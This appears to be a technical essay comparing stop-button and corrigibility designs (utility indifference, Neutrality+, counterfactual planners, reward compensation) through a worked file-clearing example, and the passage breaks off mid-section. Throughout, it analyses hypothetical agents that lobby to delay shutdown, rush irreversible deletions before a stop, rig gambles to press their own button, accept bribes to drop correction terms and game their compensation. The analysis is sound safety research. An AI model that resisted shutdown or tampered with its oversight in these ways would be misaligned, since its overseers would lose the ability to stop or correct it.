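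Fixing the chance of a press at a value other than zero doesn't help. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, considers an agent that gives a press a fixed weight of 25% in its calculations. If the agent buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button when the ticket loses, it acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

An intervention defeats the scheme because it deletes the causal arrows into the signal. In the altered model, the script still runs after a failure, but the button stays up and the disk is still ruined. Arbital describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor that uses interventions for this purpose. A suspected drawback, also described there, is that the agent can no longer account for real correlations between the button and everything else.

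The figures below compare the careful job with its rival in three situations, at a hazard of 10%. The rival is quick deletion in the first two and the bulk command with its script in the last.

| Design | Odds of a press are fixed | Hurrying makes people give up | A script presses the button if the bulk command fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the effect of the signal | waits (15 against 10) | waits (15 against 10) | waits (15 against 0.20) |
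| Intervene so that no press occurs | waits (15 against 10) | waits (15 against 10) | waits (15 against 0.20) |
| Condition on no press | waits (15 against 10) | waits (15 against 10) | hurries (15 against 20) |
| Pay nothing if a press occurs | waits (8.86 against 5.90) | hurries (8.86 against 10) | waits (8.86 against 0.12) |

### A hidden fault that blocks the button

Theorem 13 can also produce an intervention if designers choose a better event for the agent to disbelieve in. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a hidden die that the agent can't influence. With a very small probability ε, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down, no matter how hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, another mechanism presses it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. In one version of the design, almost all of the agent's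 reward comes from the cases where the button is blocked.

The agent gets no reward when the button works normally, so by Theorem 13 it acts as if the button never works normally. The agent can't influence the die, although it can influence whether the button is pressed. If the button is blocked 1% of the time and only those cases count, the careful job is worth 0.15 and quick deletion 0.10. These values stay the same even if hurrying makes people give up, because people can't affect a blocked button. The bulk command's value falls to 0.002 because the script can't press a blocked button either.

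Designers can put the random fault at different points in the chain that starts with an attempt to press the button. If the button is blocked, the attempt sends no signal. In Armstrong's original version of the idea, the fault is in the wire, so the button goes down but the signal occasionally fails to arrive. In both versions, the agent must have no way to influence the fault. If it could cause the fault when it won the lottery and prevent it when it lost, it would regain its improbability drive.

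Such an agent will also make terrible bets. According to the post, it acts as if the button's movement did not depend on whether anyone pushes it. If a fault blocks the button 1% of the time, the agent would stake 1,000 to win 1 on the button being blocked, and would lose 990 on average. The interlock agent predicts presses correctly, so it has no reason to make this bet.

### Setting the button to "pressed"

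An intervention can also make the agent plan as if a press is certain, and then the agent may have a deadline. *A shutdown problem proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI made of two subagents that must agree on every action; otherwise, the AI takes a default action. One plans for the ordinary task as if nobody will press the button, and the other plans for a safe shutdown as if somebody will. For a button that people can press at any time, the post suggests one shutdown subagent for each possible time of the first press.

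A reader objected that a subagent certain of an early press would veto any investment that pays off later. In the file-clearing case, suppose a subagent is sure the press will come at step three and cares about reward from the task. It values the careful job at 0 and quick deletion at 10, so it would push for haste. The reply in the discussion was that the shutdown subagents have a different utility function, so task rewards don't determine what they would veto. If a safe shutdown means keeping files that people have not checked, the subagent certain of a press at step three would veto the quick deletion instead. Whether the intervention makes this AI hurry therefore depends on both what each subagent values and when it expects the press.

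A similar version of the hidden-die design gives equal weight to a blocked button and an automatic press. That agent delays important decisions until it sees the button's state, because it will then know which goal to pursue. It also tries to acquire resources beforehand, since they will be useful under either goal.

Designers might instead delete the arrows into the button and leave its state uncertain, with a fixed 50% chance of a press before the careful job is finished. The agent then assumes that nothing can influence the press, so it has no reason to break the button or go out of its way to press it. Seeing a hand move towards the button doesn't change its plan either. But the careful job is now worth only 7.50, so the agent deletes the files at once. It would wait only if the designers had fixed the chance of a press below one third.

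## Will an agent hurry if it expects a stop it cannot influence?

An agent that can't change the odds of a stop has no reason to resist one, but it may hurry to avoid leaving work unfinished. Holtman's interlock agent waits because, in its planning world, it keeps working after the stop button is pressed. In other designs, the agent still expects the stop to end its work. These designs remove only its influence over the stop, or its incentive to use that influence, so it may still hurry.

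The file-clearing agent treated its hazard as fixed from the start, and it still hurried at 10% per step. Let q be the weight that the agent gives to a stop before the careful job ends. Quick deletion is worth 10 whatever q is, and the careful job is worth 15(1 − q), so the agent hurries when q is above one third. A hazard of 10% per step makes q 41%. Removing the agent's influence over the stop makes q a constant, which removes the reason to tamper with the button, but the agent will still hurry if that constant is above one third.

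### The conditions of Neutrality+

Thornley has worked out the most detailed design of this kind. He would train an agent to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. Such an agent always takes the better of two equally long lives and picks at random between a short one and a long one.

Outside the simplest settings, an agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over such lives. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives some probability to every possible shutdown time whatever it does. He then adds a premise: an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them likelier. Someone with no favorite among the ice cream flavors on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. It follows that the agent never pays merely to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. With two further consistency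 conditions and a common scale for utilities at different shutdown times, Thornley proves Neutrality+. The agent always chooses lottery X over lottery Y if

- X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set L of shutdown times, and
- Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), where both sums run over every l in L.

Here X_l is what X gives the agent if shutdown comes at time l, and u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of X_l. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of shutdown at time l under that option. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so an option does not rank higher for making a late shutdown more likely. The agent can know that it could break the button, but it gives that fact no weight.

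Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) state the same two conditions in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They describe an agent that maximizes expected utility while taking the distribution of shutdown times as fixed, "though not necessarily uniform". Their training experiments concern the random choice between lengths, and they leave tests of Neutrality+ to future work.

### Ten shutdown times or twenty

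Suppose the file-clearing agent satisfies Neutrality+, considers shutdown possible at times 1 to 10, and gives each time the same weight. Quick deletion earns 10 at each of the ten times, for a score of 100. The careful job earns nothing if shutdown comes in the first five steps and 15 if it comes later, for a score of 75, so the agent chooses quick deletion.

If the stop can come at any time from 1 to 20, quick deletion scores 200 and the careful job scores 15 × 15 = 225, so the agent chooses the careful job. The scores are equal when the last possible time is 15. More generally, with N equally weighted times, the agent chooses the careful job only if it takes fewer than N/3 steps.

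These sums leave out the real stop hazard, so closer supervision can't push the neutral agent into hurrying as it can an ordinary planner. But the agent with ten possible times still deletes the files even if the staff are almost certain to leave it alone for the first five steps. Thornley counts "never shut down" as one more possible shutdown time, which raises the scores to 110 and 90. It counts for one eleventh of the total however likely it is.

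Designers can give short and long lives unequal weights. They set the relative scales of the utilities with a rule that Thornley calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The rule uses two lotteries, each of which gives the agent a 50% chance of a short life and a 50% chance of a long one. In one lottery the agent earns an extra dollar if its life is short, and in the other it earns the dollar if its life is long. Training the agent to be indifferent between the lotteries makes a dollar count equally in both lives. If designers make a dollar in the short life count as much as 50 cents in the long one, the agent acts as if the early shutdown were half as likely as the late one.

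If rewards in the example with ten shutdown times count half when shutdown comes in the first five steps, quick deletion now scores 5 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 75, the same as the careful job. If early shutdowns count for less than half, the agent waits. Whether a neutral agent hurries therefore depends on the weights its designers choose.

### Thornley's case for investment

Thornley does not discuss haste by name, but his nearest example is a choice he calls "Exploit or Invest". Exploit adds $1 to a user's bank account at the first step. Invest adds nothing then and $3 at the second step, but there is a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the $3 payment. With equal weights, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

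The result depends on the size of the payment. If Invest paid $1.50, it would score 1.50 and taking the dollar now would score 2, so the agent would take the dollar. An ordinary planner would value that investment at about $1.49 and make it. With equal weights, the agent treats a 1% risk like a 50% one, so it can hurry when the real odds don't justify it.

Thornley compares the neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any given moment. Such a person wouldn't bother with precautions against death but would still make long-term investments, as long as the chance of imminent death was small. Someone with a few months to live and no hope of changing that might well spend their savings. He concludes that the usefulness of his agents similarly depends on designers setting the probability of early shutdown low.

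He also criticizes designs by Armstrong and by Holtman because their agents act as if they will never be shut down, and so invest even when a stop is very likely to come before the investment yields anything. But where quick action is irreversible, this behavior gives the staff time to check the list. Thornley's design is also more similar to these designs than the comparison suggests. With weights that favor late shutdowns, a neutral agent would do the careful job even if a press were 99% likely at the second step, because it also ignores the real odds.

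### Threatening to stop a hasty agent

The staff might hope to slow the agent down by threatening to shut down any agent that deletes files without a check. That threat could deter an ordinary planner with more work ahead of it, but it wouldn't deter a neutral agent. Thornley illustrates why with a choice between working and stealing. Working earns $1 and leaves a 1% chance of being shut down at the next step, while stealing earns $2 and raises that chance to 99%. If the agent isn't shut down, it earns another $100.

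The expected balance is $100 from work and $3 from theft. But theft yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley admits this is a form of recklessness. He replies that the agent still lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about the law, repeating the process until the bad effects are gone.

This reply is weaker when the harm is permanent. Retraining would make the next agent keep the payroll records but wouldn't bring back the ones this agent deleted. The designers would have to anticipate the problem and penalize unchecked deletion beforehand. With ten equally weighted shutdown times, a penalty above 2.5 at each time is enough to make the agent wait.

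Neutrality+ also doesn't cover interruptions other than the shutdown signal. Thornley treats this as an advantage, since a trash-collecting robot should still look out for cars. In his example, shutdown is certain at step five. Crossing in traffic carries a 50% chance of a crippling accident, which gives it an expected utility of 2. Waiting for a clear road has a utility of 3, so the robot waits. By the same logic, the file-clearing agent would weigh the risk from a rival program at its true probability. A 10% chance per step that the rival clears the files first lowers the value of the careful job from 225 to about 133 over twenty shutdown times. Rushing is worth 200, so the agent rushes.

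Judging each option conditional on each shutdown time has another weakness. Suppose the agent runs the bulk command, which has a 1% chance of earning 20, along with the script that presses the button after a failure. If the script is perfectly reliable and acts at once, the command must have succeeded whenever shutdown comes later. Over twenty times, the plan therefore scores about 19 × 20 = 380, well above the careful job's 225. Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because they use resources, and those that use the least would be easy to spot. He also thinks the agent would most likely commit to shutting itself down on all but the best news, which he considers fairly benign. In this example it would not be benign, because a failed command destroys the disk before the shutdown.

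### Counting ordinary work only where nobody presses

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as tailcalled proposed a different arrangement in 2021, in the post *Stop button*. It scores the same plan in two imagined branches. In one, nobody tries to press the stop button. In the other, somebody does. If V measures success at the agent's ordinary goal and B is 1 when the button goes down and the agent shuts down as a result, the agent maximizes

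U = V_f + B_s

where f marks the branch without an attempt and s the branch with one. The agent's conduct doesn't determine which branch it is in, so frightening or charming people doesn't move any probability between them.

For the file-clearing agent, V_f is 10 for quick deletion and 15 for the careful job. B_s is 1 for either plan if the agent stops when someone presses the button. The totals are 11 and 16, so the agent chooses the careful job regardless of the stop hazard. Finishing early gains nothing because cleared files earn no credit in the press branch.

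The score must leave out V_s, the ordinary work done in the press branch, or the agent can have a reason to hurry. Suppose a designer added V_s to the score. If the press comes at step three, quick deletion scores 10 in both branches, while the careful job scores 15 in only one. The totals become 21 and 16, so the agent hurries even though it still cannot change the chance of a press.

Even in the branch where nobody tries to press the button, something could fall on it. tailcalled acknowledges that such accidents give the agent a weak incentive to protect itself. They also make it slightly impatient. With a 1% chance of an accident per step, the careful job is worth 14.26 in that branch, still well above 10.

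### When does the press come?

The original definition left open whether "tries to press" meant now or at any time. tailcalled had also suggested that training should sometimes start with one kind of human behavior and later switch to the other, so that the agent couldn't tell immediately which branch it was in. A commenter took this to describe a world with two coin tosses. The first decides whether people initially want to stop the agent. The second comes at an unknown later time, changes their wishes to match its result, and decides which half of the score counts.

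Such an agent would resist early stops. Suppose, as the commenter did, that the waiting time for the second toss has a half-life of one year. If people reach for the button within three days, there is only about a 0.6% chance that the second toss has already happened. The agent may still turn out to be in the branch where ordinary work counts, and it can't do that work if people have switched it off. After twenty years, the toss has almost certainly happened, so the agent treats people's wishes as good evidence of which branch it is in and becomes less reluctant to stop.

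The ambiguity that worried the commenter about resistance would also make the agent hurry again. Suppose the first toss gives a 50% chance that people stop the agent during the careful job, and the agent can't prevent this. In half of the cases where the second toss makes ordinary work count, the agent has already been stopped. The careful job is worth 7.50 on average, while quick deletion is worth 10 because files deleted before the stop stay deleted.

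tailcalled replied that the press branch should cover every sequence of events in which somebody tries to press at some point, and that the other branch should contain only the case in which nobody ever does. An early attempt then settles the matter: ordinary work doesn't count, and the agent should shut down. No human stop can interrupt the work that does count, so the comparison returns to 15 against 10. tailcalled put the confusion down to the way the post was written, since an early draft had included the word "ever".

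The commenter still objected that an agent with this objective would have a reason to find out which branch it was in, and could do so by scaring people and watching whether they went for the button. tailcalled answered that the agent would have trained only in worlds where people's attempts didn't depend on its behavior, so it would see no point in scaring them. The commenter thought that a capable system would work out from everything else it knew that people do react to it, and would then find in deployment that real people fit neither branch. tailcalled conceded having underestimated this objection. The objection is also serious for the question of haste, because the formula no longer determines which work counts if the agent rejects both branches.

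### What people would have done

Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea of basing the reward on what people would have done also makes the relevant event independent of the agent's behavior. In the version they call the policy counterfactual, designers choose a default policy, π_0, which the agent need not follow. For an event X, such as a press, the agent uses its history h to infer the hidden state s in which things started. It then works out how likely X would have been from there under the default policy:

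I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π_0)

The sum runs over the possible starting states. The reward is I_Y × R_0 + (1 − I_Y) × R_1, so R_0 applies to the extent that X would have happened and R_1 to the extent that it wouldn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this Y is unriggable, because the agent's actions can't change the starting state.

The file-clearing agent still waits if its default policy is the careful job and it gets no reward when the staff would have pressed. But this assumes that the starting state determines whether the staff would press, perhaps because the list contains payroll records that they are bound to find. If each press is instead decided by chance at the time, I_Y is 41% in every history. The formula then multiplies all rewards by 0.59, which makes quick deletion worth 5.90 and the careful job only 5.23. The agent hurries, even though the staff's observable behaviour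 is the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the definition depends on the particular world model, and that designers may substitute an equivalent one. They would need a model that moves all the later chance events into the starting state.

The choice of default policy matters just as much. If the default is to do nothing, the staff would never have a reason to press, so the ordinary reward always applies. The real agent still faces a 10% hazard during the careful job, so it hurries, because it expects 10 from hurrying and 8.86 from the careful job.

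Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that actually pressing the button gives little control over this agent. Suppose the staff would have been happy with the default policy, but the agent does something else that alarms them and they press the button. Y is still false, so the reward still favors carrying on with the job. The press changes the agent's objective only if it reveals something about the starting state. For real control, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a separate method, the causal counterfactual, which relies on hidden events like the fault that occasionally blocks the button.

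### Does early work count when the stop comes?

These designs differ in how they treat work that the agent finishes before a stop. If that work still counts after the stop, quick deletion is worth 10 and the careful job is worth 15(1 − q). If it doesn't count, quick deletion is worth only 10(1 − q). The factor 1 − q then cancels, so the agent chooses the careful job at any fixed stop probability below 1. Both cases assume that the agent receives nothing for unfinished work.

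| Design | Does early work count when the stop comes? | Careful job | Quick deletion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary planner, fixed hazard of 10% | yes | 8.86 | 10 | hurries |
| Neutrality+, times 1 to 10 weighted equally | yes | 75 | 100 | hurries |
| Neutrality+, times 1 to 20 weighted equally | yes | 225 | 200 | waits |
| Two branches, work scored only without a press | no | 16 | 11 | waits |
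| Policy counterfactual, careful default, presses settled at the start | no | 8.86 | 5.90 | waits |
| Policy counterfactual, idle default | yes | 8.86 | 10 | hurries |

A "yes" doesn't guarantee that the agent will hurry, as the agent with twenty shutdown times shows, but it means that whether the agent waits depends on the weights. The question is also useful for proposals that don't score finished work. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a post about a related stop-button design, suggests rewarding an AI for a causal connection instead of for outcomes. If that connection had to run from people's decision to what happens to the files, the AI would get no reward for deleting them before people decided.

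Designers can let a stopped agent keep part of its reward for early work without making it hurry, if that part is small enough. If the agent keeps a share k of the reward for quick deletion, that option is worth 10(1 − q) + 10kq at a fixed q, and the agent waits if k is below (1 − q)/(2q). At a hazard of 10% per step, it waits if it would keep less than about 72% of the reward. At 20%, the limit falls to about 24%.

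## How does compensating the agent for lost reward compare?

Reward compensation credits an agent, at the moment people stop it, with the continuation value that the stop takes away. The file-clearing agent loses 15 if people stop it partway through the careful job, so its designers add 15 to its score. (No money changes hands. The payment exists only in the total that the agent tries to maximize.) Unlike Holtman's interlock agent, this one expects a stop to end its work. With k steps left and no discounting, it values the careful job at

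W(k) = (1 − h) × W(k − 1) + h × 15

which comes to 15 at any hazard. Quick deletion is still worth only 10, because an agent with nothing left to do loses nothing when people stop it and gets no compensation. The agent therefore waits.

### From a fixed payment to a calculated one

Designers could try to choose the compensation in advance. Holtman (2020) tested this in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a simulated car factory. In each of 25 time steps, an agent builds ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Each petrol car gives it a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car gives a reward of 1 throughout in the basic version. People press the button at the end of step six unless the agent lobbies. To lobby, it builds nine petrol cars in a step and uses the remaining resources to bring the press forward or delay it.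 Its lobbying power is the number of time steps by which one such action moves the press. The simulated agent predicts everything perfectly and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

Without compensation, this agent lobbies to delay the press as soon as it has any lobbying power. With a lobbying power of 2, the press never happens during the factory's lifetime. Holtman then set the power at 0.6 and varied the reward for an electric car built after the press. In the traces below, `p` marks a step of petrol car production, `e` a step of electric car production, `>` lobbying for a later press, `<` lobbying for an earlier press, and `#` the press.

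| Reward for an electric car after the press | Start of the action trace | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | `ppp>>>>>p#e` | delays the press to the end of step nine |
| 2.0 | `pppppp#e` | no lobbying |
| 2.5 | `ppp<<#e` | brings the press forward to the end of step five |

Ten petrol cars earn 20 per step before the press. If each electric car earns 2.0, ten of them also earn 20 per step after the press, so its timing makes no difference. If each earns 1.5, every step after the press earns 5 less. One lobbying action then gives up a petrol car worth 2 to delay the press by 0.6 of a step, which is worth 3 before discounting. If each earns 2.5, every step after the press earns 5 more, so the same calculation favors lobbying for an earlier press.

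Designers would have to find this exact balance before switching the agent on. If people instead chose the amount when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about it. Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated value selection for artificial agents* (2015) with the solution, which is to have the agent calculate the balance itself when the button is pressed. Armstrong had been working on indifference methods since a 2010 technical report, *Utility indifference*.

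Soares and colleagues tried a calculated payment in 2015. Where U_N is the utility of normal work, U_S the utility of shutting down and a the agent's earlier action, their correction was

E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

This design fails against the improbability drive. Holtman's simulation exposed another problem. If the agent is certain that the button will be pressed, it has to condition on the button not being pressed, which has probability zero, so the first term is undefined. The simulator set that term to zero, and the agent lobbied for delay.

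Dropping both conditions gave better results at low lobbying power, but at a power of 1 or more the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The calculation still started one step before the press, so it counted the agent's last action again under both reward functions. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 under the old function and −18 under the new one, which created a bonus of 36 when the button was pressed, and discounting made that bonus worth more the earlier it came.

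When the button is pressed, Holtman's own correction adds the reward the agent could still have earned from its current state under the old reward function and subtracts what it can earn from that state under the new one. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any lobbying power tested, from 0.2 to 5. It built petrol cars for six steps, then electric cars after the button press.

He also offered the agents a gamble that produces either 20 cars or none, with a small arm that presses the button after a loss. The 2015 design took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. The agent with Holtman's correction took it only when the chance was at least 50%, as one would expect from the odds alone. For the file-clearing agent, the untested bulk command with its button-pressing script is likewise worth just 0.20, because continuing after a failure would earn nothing, so there is no lost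 reward to compensate.

### Theorem 17

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the general form. They consider an agent whose reward function changes from R to R′ after time t, and define a *corrective reward* that it receives just after the change:

C = V*(R, y) − V(R′, π_A, y)

Here y is the history up to that point. V*(R, y) is the highest total of R the agent can expect given that history, including what it has already earned. V(R′, π_A, y) is the total of R′ the agent can expect from its own policy, π_A. For a stop signal, R would score clearing files and R′ would score staying idle.

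By Theorem 17, up to and including time t, the agent's policy maximizes the expected total of R, and after t it maximizes the expected total of R′. The proof is mostly a cancellation. Before the change, the agent expects to receive R′ + C. The expected R′ cancels against the second term of C, leaving V*(R, y), averaged over the histories that the agent's actions may lead to. That average is highest if the agent acts as though R will last. After the change, C is a constant that the agent has already received, so only R′ can affect its choices.

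The corrective reward also stops the concert robot from giving everybody a wristband. It cancels what the robot would gain from serving the extra drinks later, so the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. At the bar, it still serves anyone who has a wristband.

### Why exact compensation removes the hurry

Theorem 17 takes the time of the change as given, but a stop button has no fixed time, and the agent's behavior may affect when people press it. A short derivation covers this case.

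Let G_t be the reward that the agent has collected by time t, and let V(s_t) be its continuation value in the state it has reached. Add them:

M_t = G_t + V(s_t)

By definition, V is the most that an unstopped agent can expect. No action can therefore raise M on average:

E[M_(t+1)] ≤ M_t

The two sides are equal when the agent takes the action that would be best if nobody could stop it. In the file-clearing example, M starts at 15. Every step of careful checking leaves it at 15, since the agent has earned nothing yet and can still expect 15. Quick deletion lowers it to 10, since the agent has earned 10 and can expect no more.

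Now suppose people stop the agent at time τ and it receives V(s_τ) in compensation. Its total is

G_τ + V(s_τ) = M_τ

If M cannot rise on average from one step to the next, it cannot have risen on average by the time of the stop either. (This is the optional stopping theorem, and M is a supermartingale.) So E[M_τ] ≤ V(s_0), the starting value for an agent that nobody could stop. The best policy for such an agent reaches this limit exactly, whatever the distribution of τ. An agent with exact compensation can therefore do no better than to behave as though nobody will stop it, because rushing lowers M and being stopped does not recover the loss.

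Compensation works even if the agent's actions determine whether the button is pressed. If the staff give up on pressing it once the files are gone, the compensated agent still compares 15 with 10 and waits. Effective disbelief fails in that case. The compensated agent also waits if a stop after one step is certain, although its whole score of 15 is then compensation for a job it has barely begun.

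The result rests on several assumptions:

- The payment equals the continuation value as the agent itself estimates it. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that if the agent's world model differs from the true one, the calculation has to use the agent's.
- The estimate takes account of anything the press reveals. If the staff press because they have learned that the disk is about to fail, a payment of 15 is too high.
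- The payment deducts whatever the agent can still earn after the stop.
- Every kind of stop triggers the payment. If cutting the power does not, the agent will hurry to avoid a power cut.
- The task ends after a limited number of steps, or rewards are bounded and discounted.

Compensating the agent for lost reward doesn't remove impatience that has other causes, such as discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, exact compensation restores only 8.86, so the agent deletes the files immediately, as the interlock agent does.

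### The same behavior by two routes

Holtman has built both kinds of agent for the same task: letting people improve a reward function while the agent is running. People upload each new version at an input terminal, and they can stop the agent by uploading an emergency-stop version prepared in advance. An agent that simply maximizes whatever reward function the terminal supplies has a strong incentive to take over the terminal. In Holtman's example, the agent earns 10 per step by doing honest work but could earn 10^10000 per step by uploading its own function. The difference is so large that the agent would gain by fighting the people in its way even if it had only a 1% chance of overpowering them.

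In the earlier version, the agent expects its reward function to change and gets compensation when it does. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, adds a balancing term at each change:

V_old(s) − V_new(s)

He proves that the agent then always chooses the action that an agent with the current function would choose if that function could never change. The proof holds for any states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, as long as the terminal correctly reports which function was in force one step earlier.

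The 2021 version is a counterfactual planner. In its planning world, the present reward function scores every future step, whatever later appears at the terminal. Holtman states that the two designs produce "exactly the same compute core behavior". This follows from his earlier proof, because both agents pick the best plan for the current function as if it were permanent, so they can differ only in how they break ties.

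In the ideal case, then, both agents value the careful job at 15, but the planner has the counterfactual in its world model and the compensated agent has it in its reward. The planner's value is 15 because it expects to finish. At a hazard of 10% per step, the compensated agent's 15 consists of 8.86 from finishing the job and 6.14 from compensation. Holtman considers the compensated version more opaque because its balancing term in effect opens extra virtual worlds inside the agent's calculations, whereas designers can check the planner's properties by looking at a diagram.

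Compensation has a practical advantage with systems that have no world model. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how it works in Sarsa, a learning algorithm that updates its estimate of an action's value from the action it takes next. Suppose an overseer forces the file-clearing agent to idle when it was going to continue checking. Sarsa would count the forced idleness against the careful job, and after enough interruptions the agent might learn to hurry. The correction adds back

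α × γ × [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, a the intended action and a′ the forced one, and Q gives the estimated value of an action in a state. If continuing is worth 15, idling is worth 0, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting, the correction is 1.5. Q-learning, a related algorithm, needs no correction because it updates from the best next action instead of the one taken. This works for interruptions that override an action, after which learning goes on. If each interruption ended the training run with no further reward, Q-learning would also learn that careful work often comes to nothing.

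### When the payment is wrong

Compensation and counterfactual planning lead to different behavior when the compensation is inexact. Suppose designers give the agent a flat reward of 15 for any stop in the first five steps. At a hazard of 10%, the careful job is worth 8.86 + 6.14 = 15. Quick deletion earns 10 at once and a 41% chance of another 15, which makes 16.14, so the agent hurries. Changing the flat amount doesn't help, because it adds the same expected reward to both options and leaves quick deletion 1.14 ahead. The compensation has to depend on how much reward the agent could still have earned.

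Underpaying is less of a problem for haste. Let f be the share of the lost value that the agent gets back, and let q be the chance of a stop before the careful job ends. The agent waits if

15 × [(1 − q) + f × q] > 10

which means that f must exceed 1 − 1/(3q). At a hazard of 10% per step, about 19% is enough. At 20% per step the agent needs about half, and if a stop is certain it needs two thirds. An error of a few percent in the continuation value would therefore not make this agent hurry.

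Partial compensation leaves the agent a reason to resist. With half of the lost value restored and a hazard of 10%, the careful job is worth 11.93. The agent therefore waits, but it would sacrifice up to 3.07 to disable the button. Holtman saw a weak form of this in the car factory. He gave the agent only 90% of the correction so that it would care somewhat about what happens after the press and avoid building an assembly line that nobody could stop. It built a line with a stop function, but it also began to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

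| Payment when people stop the agent | Careful job | Quick deletion | Result | What controlling the stop is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.86 | 10 | hurries | up to 5.00, by preventing it |
| Half of the lost value | 11.93 | 10 | waits | up to 3.07, by preventing it |
| All of the lost value | 15 | 10 | waits | nothing |
| Twice the lost value | 21.14 | 10 | waits | up to 8.86, by causing it |
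| A flat 15 in the first five steps | 15 | 16.14 | hurries | up to 8.86, by causing it |

Errors that affect only some states can create a new kind of time pressure. Suppose a separate program calculates the compensation and wrongly values the job at 25 once the agent has dumped all the files into a temporary folder. The agent knows that the job is still worth only 15 from there. If it can press its own stop button, it will dump the files and press it. Now suppose it can't press the button, but sees a hand moving towards it and puts the chance of a stop in the next step at 95%. One more step of checking is worth 15 and dumping the files is worth about 24.5, so the agent rushes to dump them before the stop.

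A counterfactual planner that relied on the same faulty program might also dump the files, but it would gain nothing from being stopped afterward, so it would have no reason to dump them before someone could press the button. It would later receive less reward than it had estimated, whereas a compensated agent would receive the overestimated amount when it was stopped.

The agent might also tamper with the calculation. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage in an appendix to the car-factory paper. The correction subtracts the reward that an agent with only the post-press reward function could get. The real agent can increase its compensation by building a device that wrecks electric car production whenever it detects an agent with only that function. The real agent has a different, combined function, so the device goes off only in the imagined case, where it reduces the subtracted amount.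 When this option was available in the simulation, the agent took it and then lobbied for an earlier press to get the increased compensation sooner.

Holtman considers hiding the reward function behind shielding and noise, but prefers a revised correction in which the imagined agent physically carries the same reward function as the real one. If a stopped agent receives zero reward whatever happens, as in the file-clearing example, the correction has nothing to subtract and provides no benefit.

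### Did the car factory test haste?

None of Holtman's runs in the car-factory paper offers the agent a choice between quick, irreversible work and slow, careful work. The closest is a test of investment, in which the agent may interrupt petrol production at a given step to improve the assembly line and then build 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The compensated agent invested whether the opportunity came at step three, four, five or six. When it came at step six, people pressed the button immediately afterwards, so the agent never used the improvement.

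By the simulation's figures, an agent that planned around the press and could not lobby would have stopped investing earlier. An investment at step five gives up 20 in production for an extra 20 one step later, which is worth 18 after discounting. Such an agent would take the 20 immediately, while the compensated agent invests, showing the patience that the derivation predicts. But Holtman ran no uncorrected agent in this test, the date of the press was certain, and early production did no harm that people could have prevented with more time.

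### Would the agent keep its compensation?

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting their corrective reward, which is a weakness. The second term of C subtracts whatever the agent's later policy will earn under R′. If the agent later does badly under R′, the subtraction shrinks by the same amount, so the total is still V*(R, y). Before the change, the agent therefore has no incentive to do well afterwards. They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε) times the second term for a small ε. This gives the agent a small incentive to do well under R′, and they expect it would probably still follow Theorem 17.

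Holtman's correction subtracts what an agent that faithfully maximizes the post-press reward function would earn, rather than what the actual agent will earn. An agent that tampers with its post-press function therefore earns less than the correction subtracts, and it loses the difference. He proves that the agent has an incentive to preserve this function whenever a press has some chance of happening. In the simulation, the agent was indifferent to changing the post-press reward for a petrol car from −2 to 0.5, since electric cars at 1 would still be the better choice, but it rejected any change to 1 or more.

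Holtman attributes part of the pessimism of Soares and colleagues to their model, which places the reward function outside the world. An agent in that model has no reason to protect its reward function because nothing can damage it. Holtman makes the function part of the world state, and the agent uses its current reward function to judge any altered successor.

This gives the agent a reason not to delete its correction term, but not always a strong one. In one run a visitor, the "Bribal Cat", offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and afterwards lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it took about 5,000 cars to bribe the agent. Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers such as meteorites,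 and would also make it easy to blackmail.

A large enough bribe would also get the file-clearing agent to delete its compensation. Without the compensation, it would become an ordinary planner and, at a hazard of 10%, delete the files for a reward of 10. Under its present reward function, that is 5 less than the careful job, so it would refuse a bribe of 4 but accept one of 6. It would then hurry to act before a stop signal again.

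### Paying for a prediction in advance

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also puts the counterfactual into the reward, but the agent receives this reward at each step, without waiting for a stop. The reward equals the agent's own prediction of how well its chosen action would turn out if it could refuse to be stopped. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, and the method applies to any update that people send through a designated channel.

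The construction gives the agent a real option to refuse updates without penalty. Each action has two versions, a_0, which refuses, and a_1, which accepts. On its own, this option would remove the agent's reason to hurry in the file-clearing example but create a worse problem, because the agent would do the careful job for a reward of 15 and refuse every stop.

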